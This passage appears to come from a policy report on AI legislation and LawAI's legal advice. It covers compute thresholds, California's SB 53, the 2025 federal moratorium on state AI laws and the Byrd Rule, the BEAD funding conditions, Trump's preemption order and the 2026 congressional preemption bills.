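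A trigger based on size can miss specialised models, which may be dangerous even if they need little computation. Researchers once had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, some of them possibly deadlier than known chemical agents. To cover such tools, Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that regulators could easily verify how much of a model's data was biological, and note that some of these models may need so little computation that a threshold is useless.

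### A model just over the line

Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer plans a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter per token, training will take 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, so the developer knows before training starts that the law will apply.

A regulator can check the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), also give 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so the records exist even if the developer rents its machines.

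When LawAI published its paper on definitions in September 2024, no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, cites a later count by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The list of models above 10²⁶ is probably incomplete. It omits Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House in April 2026, and many developers don't publish the figures an outsider would need to estimate a model's compute.

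As training methods improve, equally capable models soon fall below a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, matching the model in the example *t* months later takes only 1.2 × 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/9) operations. The requirement drops below 10²⁶ in about two and a half months and below the EU's 10²⁵ in under three years. The leading developers usually use these gains to train a stronger model, so they stay above the threshold. Companies slightly behind them fall below it, even though their models can do what the leaders' models could do when legislators set it.

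Techniques applied after the main training run widen the gap. According to the article, they can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A second developer could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, add techniques equivalent to six times the training compute, and match the model in the example. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but this makes little difference. Observers in 2025 estimated that such work made up 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, which would bring the second model to at most 2.5 × 10²⁵.

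Developers can also use the computation later, while the model is answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it ran for longer on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the same objection to frontier AI rules around the world. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already called the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing.

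Which computation counts toward a threshold is also open to dispute. The EU includes the computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. California's SB 53 mentions only the original training run and later modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data, the total is above 10²⁶ by the EU's method but arguably below it by California's. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions, such as whether to count a failed run that the developer had to restart.

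LawAI's authors accept most of these limits. They describe a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Capability tests can then show which of these models are dangerous. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a harmless model would pass the tests. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, since the law would not require anyone to test them. A lower threshold would catch some of them but create more work for developers and regulators. The EU's power to designate individual models addresses these cases more directly, if officials hear about the model in time.

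### Who may change the number

An agency could update the definition faster than a legislature could amend the statute, but agency rulemaking is also slow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates of how long federal agencies take to make a rule, ranging from six months to more than four years. The average was about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. At a doubling every nine months, algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of 4 over 1.5 years and 25 over 3.5 years, so a threshold that took 3.5 years to update would already be out of date when published.

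Rulemaking has legal shortcuts. An agency can skip the public comment period for "good cause", an exception the government used for decades to issue weekly rules on how much of certain crops growers could sell. Congress can also set deadlines, or allow an agency to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Minor changes to a number should take less time than a whole new rule.

An agency must also be able to defend an updated definition in court, which has become harder. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and give the agency's view weight only as far as it persuades them.

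Bullock and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but not to define the term in more detail. In 2010 the department decided that motors of up to 3 horsepower were small. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that the limit should be 1 horsepower. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, the court might instead choose the definition that fitted the statute better, and the manufacturers would have a better chance.

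A federal law might cover any model performing as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but not say who works out the equivalent for later years. An agency might calculate that, after 18 months of progress, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations were enough. A developer just above that figure could sue, and a judge would have to decide what "performing as well" means for systems that experts find hard to compare. Congress can prevent this by expressly telling a named agency to define the term and keep the definition current. *Loper Bright* leaves such instructions intact, so Bullock and colleagues think Justice Elena Kagan, who mentioned AI in her dissent, probably somewhat overstated the decision's importance for AI.

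An express instruction can still be too narrow if it lets an agency change only the number of operations, because the agency may be unable to respond when some other measure becomes more important. A looser instruction might not satisfy the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. In the paper's example, Congress lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set the "technical conditions" that decide which models need a licence. Ten years later, someone invents a powerful kind of AI that takes little compute to train, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly authorised the bureau to extend licensing so far.

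Congress could give the agency almost unlimited discretion, but this would let unelected officials choose which companies to regulate. It might also violate the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its legislative power. A statute now needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

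LawAI's advice therefore suggests a clause that explicitly grants the power and sets specific limits on it. For example, the clause could say that the secretary of commerce shall define "frontier model", shall review the definition every year, may use measures other than training compute, and shall include only models that are among the most capable in some field or that substantially raise the risk of mass casualties. The permission to change measures would help against a major questions challenge, and the limits would help against a nondelegation challenge. Some risk in court would remain, because Congress can't be perfectly clear about a technology that nobody has invented.

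### The comments to California's working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better basis for legislation. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025, and LawAI staff sent comments on 8 April. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, say the opinions are their own, not the institute's.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo wrote the part about scope. They agreed with the draft that compute thresholds were, for now, better than thresholds based on the developer. In response to the argument from o1, they said that computation at the time of use does improve results, but that for any fixed amount of it, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. They mainly asked the group to put more emphasis on updating. They wanted a competent body to review definitions at regular intervals, with a purpose clause to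 stop it from going too far. Such a clause could extend a law "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date". They also suggested exemptions and lighter duties for some developers, so that disputes about small companies would not all depend on one number.

Arnold and Bernardo wrote that the definition in the final draft of SB 1047 could be updated only for inflation. This is hard to reconcile with the bill, under which a state agency would have set new compute thresholds from 2027, as Bullock and colleagues had explained six months earlier. The fairer criticism, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes to the bill's opponents, is that no one could have added other measures to the definition.

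On whistleblowers, Bullock and Arnold objected to language suggesting that employees who report a danger when no law has been broken should be protected only if the company has violated its own policies. Such a rule would reward companies for having weak policies. They recommended protecting anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as federal law does for government employees. They also asked for an official hotline or office to receive reports.

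Gabriel Weil and Arnold argued in the third part that the draft expected too much of insurance, because a company that can't be held liable for harm has little reason to insure against it. They also opposed safe harbours, which would protect developers from lawsuits in return for modest steps such as publishing information. They compared liability to a carbon price, arguing that decades of good information about climate change had not been enough to make fossil fuel companies act on it.

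The group published its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), on 17 June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the report described training compute thresholds as possibly the "most attractive option". The draft had already leaned that way, so LawAI can't take much credit. The group seems to have been less receptive on liability. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary, says the report encouraged some legal protection for companies that report incidents and follow best practices, which is close to what Weil and Arnold had warned against.

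LawAI later wrote that it had recommended "substantive changes" and was satisfied with the final report. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) confirms that the final version took account of public feedback but does not say whose, so LawAI's satisfaction is weak evidence that its comments changed the report.

California turned parts of the report into law with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which allows a closer comparison with the comments.

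| Subject | What LawAI staff asked for | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Regular reviews by a capable body that can change the definition | The Department of Technology advises the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, but can't change anything itself |
| Purpose of updates | A clause that limits them to the most advanced or risky models | Says the definition should apply to models "at the frontier" |
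| Different duties | Lighter requirements for some developers | Every developer above 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information and report serious incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting serious danger even if no rule is broken | Provides this, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents |
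| Liability | Clear liability and no broad safe harbour | Provides neither; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The resemblance on whistleblowers is the closest, but it is poor evidence of influence because Bullock and Arnold cited SB 53 in April as a bill that already protected reports of critical risks. On definitions, the statute requires the department to consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a developer can know that it is covered. These criteria closely match the three considerations already in the working group's draft. LawAI's staff had proposed four more, of which only clarity has any real counterpart in the statute's list.

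The weak power to update the thresholds is the largest departure from their advice. The European Commission can amend its thresholds itself, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. California's legislature has to pass a new law each time, which avoids disputes about delegation but delays updates. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine don't explain the choice, since they concern federal agencies.

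New York signed its RAISE Act in December 2025, and CSIS reports that the final text adopted California's compute and revenue criteria. Legislators dropped whistleblower protections and a separate category for distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of larger ones. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law protects whistleblowers.

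### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan want legislators to base the trigger for regulation on a company's spending instead of its models. The sample text in their paper would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The exact sum matters less to them than the use of a company-based trigger. They favor this approach because frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and a generalist legislator can understand a budget more easily than a training run. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan has also written with LawAI's researchers.

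Their best argument is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, that are dangerous together. A law about companies can cover all of these cases. It also does not need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, because it can require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision.

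In the earlier example, both developers would be covered if they spent enough, regardless of how many operations their models took. But the proposal would not cover a small company that cheaply copies last year's most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They are less worried that a large company would split itself up to stay below the spending threshold, because courts have dealt with this tactic in banking and labour law, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

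SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer's revenue determines how much it must do, and several of the duties concern the company's general conduct. The statute counts affiliates' revenue, so that a company can't escape the heavier duties by splitting up. But revenue is a worse measure than spending for setting these duties. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing yet would have only the lighter duties, even if its model was the most powerful in the world.

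This compromise also has the weakness of a compute threshold, since a large company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would not be covered. A law could instead make either condition enough, covering companies that train a model above the threshold or spend more than a set amount on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations as possibilities. This law would cover o1-mini's developer because of its size, and a smaller company once it trained a large enough model. Only a small company with an efficient model would still be outside the law, and to cover it legislators would need something like the EU's power of designation.

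### Bills with LawAI's drafting

LawAI lists model legislation among its services to state and federal legislatures in 2025, but it names no bills, and no known public record credits it with the text of one. SB 53 mentions the working group's report in its findings but not the people who commented on it.

The claim may still be true, since legislators seldom say who supplied their wording and staff often rewrite a model text before introducing it. But without a bill number, outsiders can't check whether LawAI's clauses became law, or whether the bills it worked on followed its own advice about updating.

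## Legal advice in the dispute over state AI laws

LawAI's advice is easier to check in the 2025 dispute over a federal moratorium on state AI laws, because its lawyers published their interpretations of the moratorium while Congress was still rewriting it. On 22 May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that, unusually, included the moratorium. Section 43201(c) would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI for ten years, with some exceptions. It set no federal standard to replace those laws.

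The ban covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The last category included any process built on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. Many ordinary credit scores would have qualified. States could still enforce criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and rules that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike.

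### The House text and the Byrd Rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority, which the Republicans had. The Byrd Rule keeps other policies out of such bills. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to a non-budgetary purpose. A provision that fails these tests can stay if it is a necessary term or condition of one that meets them. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, reviews the text beforehand, and the majority party normally follows her advice.

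On 30 May, Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the moratorium failed on every count. The moratorium accompanied a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems, and Weil thought it absurd to call a nationwide ban on state AI laws a necessary condition of that spending. He also cited two pieces of advice from the parliamentarian in 2021. She had found the budgetary effects of a higher minimum wage merely incidental, although the Congressional Budget Office expected them to be substantial, and had reached a similar conclusion about legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Weil argued that the moratorium's link to the budget was much weaker than in either case.

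*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) sets out two replies from supporters. The first is that the moratorium was part of a larger plan to modernise government AI, and the second is that a single national market might raise growth and therefore tax revenue. But nearly any economic regulation affects growth, including the minimum wage, so the Byrd Rule would exclude little if the second reply were accepted.

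Weil also considered whether Republicans might get around the rule by overruling the parliamentarian, which takes a simple majority. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already called doing so on other issues "totally akin to killing the filibuster", so Weil expected the House text to fail. The parliamentarian never ruled on it, because senators replaced it with a version that was more likely to pass.

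### The case for a broad moratorium

Kevin Frazier, a LawAI affiliate and a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made one of the fullest cases for the moratorium with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, mostly in the states. Frazier and Thierer argued that a company selling software nationally might have to follow dozens of different laws, and that start-ups could least afford the lawyers. They cited two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each of which would have imposed its own reporting and audit requirements.

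Frazier and Thierer's main precedent was the internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from shutting companies out of the telecommunications market, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating a new tax system to replace them. Frazier and Thierer also argued that people would still be protected under the moratorium because laws on fraud, discrimination, defective products and privacy would continue to apply to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium, accepted in ARI (2025) that federal preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance.

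These are good reasons for Congress to set national rules for a national market, but less convincing reasons to block state rules for a decade before it has set any of its own. The argument about general laws also weakens the argument about uniformity, because privacy and consumer protection laws differ between states too, and companies would still have to follow all of them.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to write laws that did not single out AI. Instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, for example, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems" used by lenders. But a safe law would still have been hard to draft, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium stopped states from regulating. The state would have had to argue that its law treated them like comparable systems that the moratorium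 did not cover.

Weil disagreed with Frazier and Thierer about the text itself, since he did not think the House version exempted general laws. Both he and Frazier had ties to LawAI, so people around the institute were arguing publicly on opposite sides. The biographies published with their articles did not mention these ties. Weil's gave only his post at Touro Law, although LawAI's comments to California that April had listed him and colleagues as its staff. Frazier's named only his university and the legal publication Lawfare.

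### The Senate version and the broadband money

Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition for federal grants. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021, has $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. Cruz's text added $500 million, and states that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

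Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, decided that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech called her decision a surprise, and the Center for American Progress had predicted that even a conditional moratorium would probably fail. Weil had criticised a nationwide ban, whereas MacDonough approved a condition on a grant, so her decision does not show that he was wrong. The new approach lost the moratorium some goodwill. The International Center for Law & Economics thought state AI laws deserved a pause, but its *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* called the link to broadband "a blunt instrument".

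Senators then disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said his revised text did not affect earlier BEAD grants, according to a 25 June news report reposted on longform.social (2025). Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the text still held $42 billion "hostage", as quoted in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025).

In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained how the text could support both claims. Subsection (p) applied the condition only to money made available "on and after" the date of enactment, as Cruz said. But the bill also changed subsection (g), the programme's existing rule on taking money back, to let Commerce withdraw "grant funds" from any state "not in compliance" with the moratorium. The clause did not limit this power to new grants. A state that accepted a little of the new money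 and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore lose all of its BEAD funding.

Utah had $317 million in BEAD funding. If it received the same share of the new $500 million, it would get about $3.7 million and put its existing grant, 85 times as much, at risk. Bullock and Arnold thought that even a state that refused the new money might have to accept the moratorium. If Commerce withdrew the state's old grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state could get the money back only by agreeing to the moratorium.

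They called their reading of subsection (g) clear and unambiguous. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo dated 26 June and published a few days later, more cautiously described that reading as the most likely outcome in court. The memo presented the clause as a possible Byrd Rule violation that MacDonough might already have noticed.

The other problem in the memo was who could enforce the moratorium. Under subsection (q), "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof" could enforce a law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI. This wording directly prohibits states from enforcing such laws and does not leave enforcement of the moratorium to the Commerce Department. Courts have let companies sue under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act, for example in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). An AI company might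 therefore ask a federal court to declare that a state could not enforce its law, or use the moratorium as a defence if the state sued.

Arnold and Bullock argued that this went beyond a "necessary term or condition" of the grant. A state can promise the Commerce Department that it will not enforce certain laws, and the department can take its money back if the state breaks the promise. But a company that has no part in the grant may sue years later, and its lawsuit can block the law itself. Arnold and Bullock suggested amending the text so that the only penalty was losing the new money. The amendment would have removed a legal weakness from a proposal they distrusted, but it would also have let states drop out knowing how much money they would lose.

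Their argument about private lawsuits is less certain than their argument about money. The airline law binds every state, whereas this prohibition applied only to states that took a grant, and courts are often reluctant to let outsiders enforce the terms of federal grants. Still, the text did not rule out such lawsuits, which a drafter could have done by adding a sentence.

### The Blackburn amendment

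Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve laws against child sexual abuse material and her state's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying artists' voices without permission. On 29 June the moratorium's supporters offered her a new text. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and named both kinds of law as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which states could continue to enforce. But such laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

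LawAI published its analysis at 9:55 that evening. In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it named. The burden test came at the end of a list whose last item was the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The ELVIS Act was safe if the test applied only to the common law, but if the test applied to the whole list, the Act would probably fail it because AI companies bear nearly all of the Act's effects.

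A comma separated the list from the test that followed, which suggested that the test applied to the whole list. Arnold and Bullock added that the common law is so general that it rarely burdens AI specifically, so a test for the common law alone would have had little purpose. A state could have replied that Congress would hardly name a law as an example of what it was protecting and then remove the protection in the same sentence. Courts try to avoid readings that make words pointless, so Arnold and Bullock may have been too confident about the outcome. Their prediction that companies would go to court over the issue was better supported.

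The phrase "generally applicable" was unclear. It plainly excludes a law such as California's SB 53, which is written for AI developers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no cases that settled how it would apply to harder examples. One is the ELVIS Act, which prohibits copying a voice by any technology but which Tennessee passed because of AI. Just Security has since noted that the phrase resembles a test from religious freedom cases and that courts may interpret it in ways legislators do not expect.

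### The vote and what LawAI contributed

MacDonough had allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill under the Byrd Rule, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. As a result, nobody had to decide whether Arnold and Bullock were right about the remaining problems.

There is no good evidence that LawAI's commentaries changed the result. Blackburn gave up on the compromise the day after LawAI criticised it, but she had objected to the moratorium before and had her own staff and allies to advise her. Republicans Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium. The margin is little evidence of persuasion either, since even Cruz voted for removal at the end.

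The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted LawAI's reading of the clause on withdrawing grants. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website also concluded that the full $42.45 billion was at risk, using Utah as its example, but it may have done so independently. Within days, LawAI had helped explain an obscure clause to people who were arguing about it, including conservatives.

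### Trump's executive order

In November 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order against those laws leaked. The attempt in Congress failed again, and President Trump signed the order on 11 December, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

The day after the leak, Bullock (2025) published *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*. He explained that a president generally cannot cancel state laws by order, and that the draft did not try to. Instead, it directed federal officials to pressure states in four ways.

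| Instruction in the order | Bullock's main doubt |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department sues states over their AI laws | The best-known constitutional argument is weak |
| Agencies withhold grants from states with "onerous" AI laws | Congress may not have allowed this condition, but the threat could work anyway |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard | The commission appears to have no authority over AI developers |
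| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its statute overrides state AI laws | A policy statement cannot normally override anything by itself |

The constitutional argument uses the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from burdening that trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) applied the doctrine to state AI bills in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. They would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders but leave the national market to Congress.

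Bullock replied by citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions. Most farms affected were in other states, but the law treated Californian farms the same way. He read the case to mean that a state law is usually safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses, which the main AI laws do not. Under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts also strike down laws whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. Bullock thought judges would be unwilling to tell New York's legislature that its AI safety law had too few benefits.

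Supporters of preemption say that AI is different from pork. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce and speech than older products were. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, whereas a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. This difference could matter if a state dictated how to train models, but it matters less for laws like SB 53, because a company can publish one safety document that satisfies several states.

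Bullock called the commerce clause argument "legally meritless" in November. In December, after more research, he changed this to "legally dubious" in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), but still predicted that the argument would fail. He also noticed that the signed order no longer criticised SB 53 by name, and now considered it probable, rather than virtually certain, that the administration would target the law. The signed order exempted state child safety laws only in the section asking for a proposal to Congress, not in the sections on lawsuits and grants.

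He expected the threat to grants to have the most effect, because a poor rural state might give up an AI law to keep its broadband money even if it could win in court. More than $21 billion of BEAD money was at stake. In November he said he did not know whether the government could legally withhold it. He thought the states could plausibly argue that the broadband statute did not authorise the condition, that the decision was arbitrary, and that the pressure was so strong that it amounted to coercion.

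Two of these arguments look weaker after a closer study by McGrail (2026), *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a former Commerce Department adviser, pointed out that the statute exempts BEAD decisions from the law courts usually use to review arbitrary agency action. Coercion would also be hard to prove. The Supreme Court had found it where states stood to lose over 10% of their budgets, but even the most exposed states would lose only 2 to 3% here. McGrail thought the states had the better case on authority, since Congress had fixed each state's share by formula and never mentioned AI. But the statute requires the reviewing court to uphold decisions except in cases such as corruption or fraud, so a court might never reach that argument.

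An early test of the order came in Colorado, whose AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination, was the one law Trump had criticised by name. In 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against the act, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days later, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 14 May, before any court had decided the lawsuits, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement.

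Bullock had predicted that the department's lawyers would find few good targets. He had also written that an attack on this law might meet little resistance in Colorado, where Polis himself disliked it. The second prediction was more useful, because the administration got most of what it wanted there without winning the legal argument. Bullock's view of that argument therefore remains untested. Elsewhere, the order did not stop legislators. More than half the states had together passed over 100 new AI laws by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), though they might have passed more without the order.

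### Bullock's terms for preemption

Bullock writes that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, because developers sell across state lines. He does not oppose preemption as such, and in *AI Federalism* (2025) he argues that Congress should first decide what federal policy should be, then override narrow groups of state laws and adjust the boundary between federal and state authority over the years.

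His evidence comes from the history of airline and electricity regulation. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 after decades of experience with air travel. The act stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but left alone state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. Cities regulated electricity first, then states did, and in 1935 federal officials took over wholesale sales between states. Nobody could have worked out these boundaries a few years after the invention of the aeroplane or the light bulb. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion in its own history of preemption.

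He draws four recommendations from this. First, preemption should be only as broad as the new federal rules, so a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers could replace the matching parts of SB 53, but not state laws on self-driving cars. Second, Congress should name specific, well-understood types of state law to preempt. Third, if it wants no regulation in some area, it should decide that openly instead of promising to write rules later. Fourth, the arrangement should be temporary, so that legislators can learn from it.

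He used a proposal by Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, to show what this might look like. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed a federal transparency law in exchange for three years of preemption in algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock thought the balance was about right but the mental health category was too broad, and suggested that two years might be better than three.

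The internet fits Bullock's history least well, because Congress acted early. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws on liability for users' posts, and in 1998 it limited online taxes. Bullock can answer that each law dealt with one well-defined subject, unlike a ban on nearly all AI regulation. But the two laws suggest that early preemption can work if it is narrow, so his case against broad preemption is stronger than his case against early preemption. He acknowledges that under his approach, some bad state laws will take effect before Congress removes them.

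### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered the kind of exchange Bullock had asked for. Large developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

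In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. It would fund a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year and let it license independent auditors. Without licensing, he argued, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who would compete for business by being lenient. Even so, he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption of state laws was too broad.

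Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Similarly, a state law on chatbots might count as regulating AI development if companies could obey it only by retraining a model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new AI law and a Texas law against building systems meant to produce child abuse material.

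*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in Out of Control, accused him of reading "AI development" where the draft had "AI model development". The draft defined a model as the trained numerical weights and expressly preserved state laws on products that use a model. Many companies build chatbots and hiring tools on models that others have trained. They can meet most state rules with filters, warnings and age checks, without changing the weights. The Texas law also bars penalties for systems that nobody has deployed.

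The reply is more convincing on the Texas and Colorado laws, and Bullock's "almost certainly" was too strong. His concern is still reasonable for a smaller group of laws. Suppose a state required chatbots never to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and filters proved too easy to evade. A developer might have to change the model's training to comply, and a judge would then have to decide whether the state had "specifically" regulated development. The reply calls this an interesting question and says the answer is probably no. Adding a clarifying sentence to the bill, as Bullock had asked, could settle it.

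Others opposed any exchange. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. The conservative congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its federal rules mainly cover the same subjects, so its preemption comes close to matching their scope, as Bullock recommended. It also protects general laws, rules for companies that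 deploy AI, and safeguards for children. However, many critics had asked for narrower preemption, and no public evidence shows whose advice the sponsors followed.

None of the 11 AI bills that House committees cleared that summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI regulation, and the Federal Trade Commission had only proposed its policy statement. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

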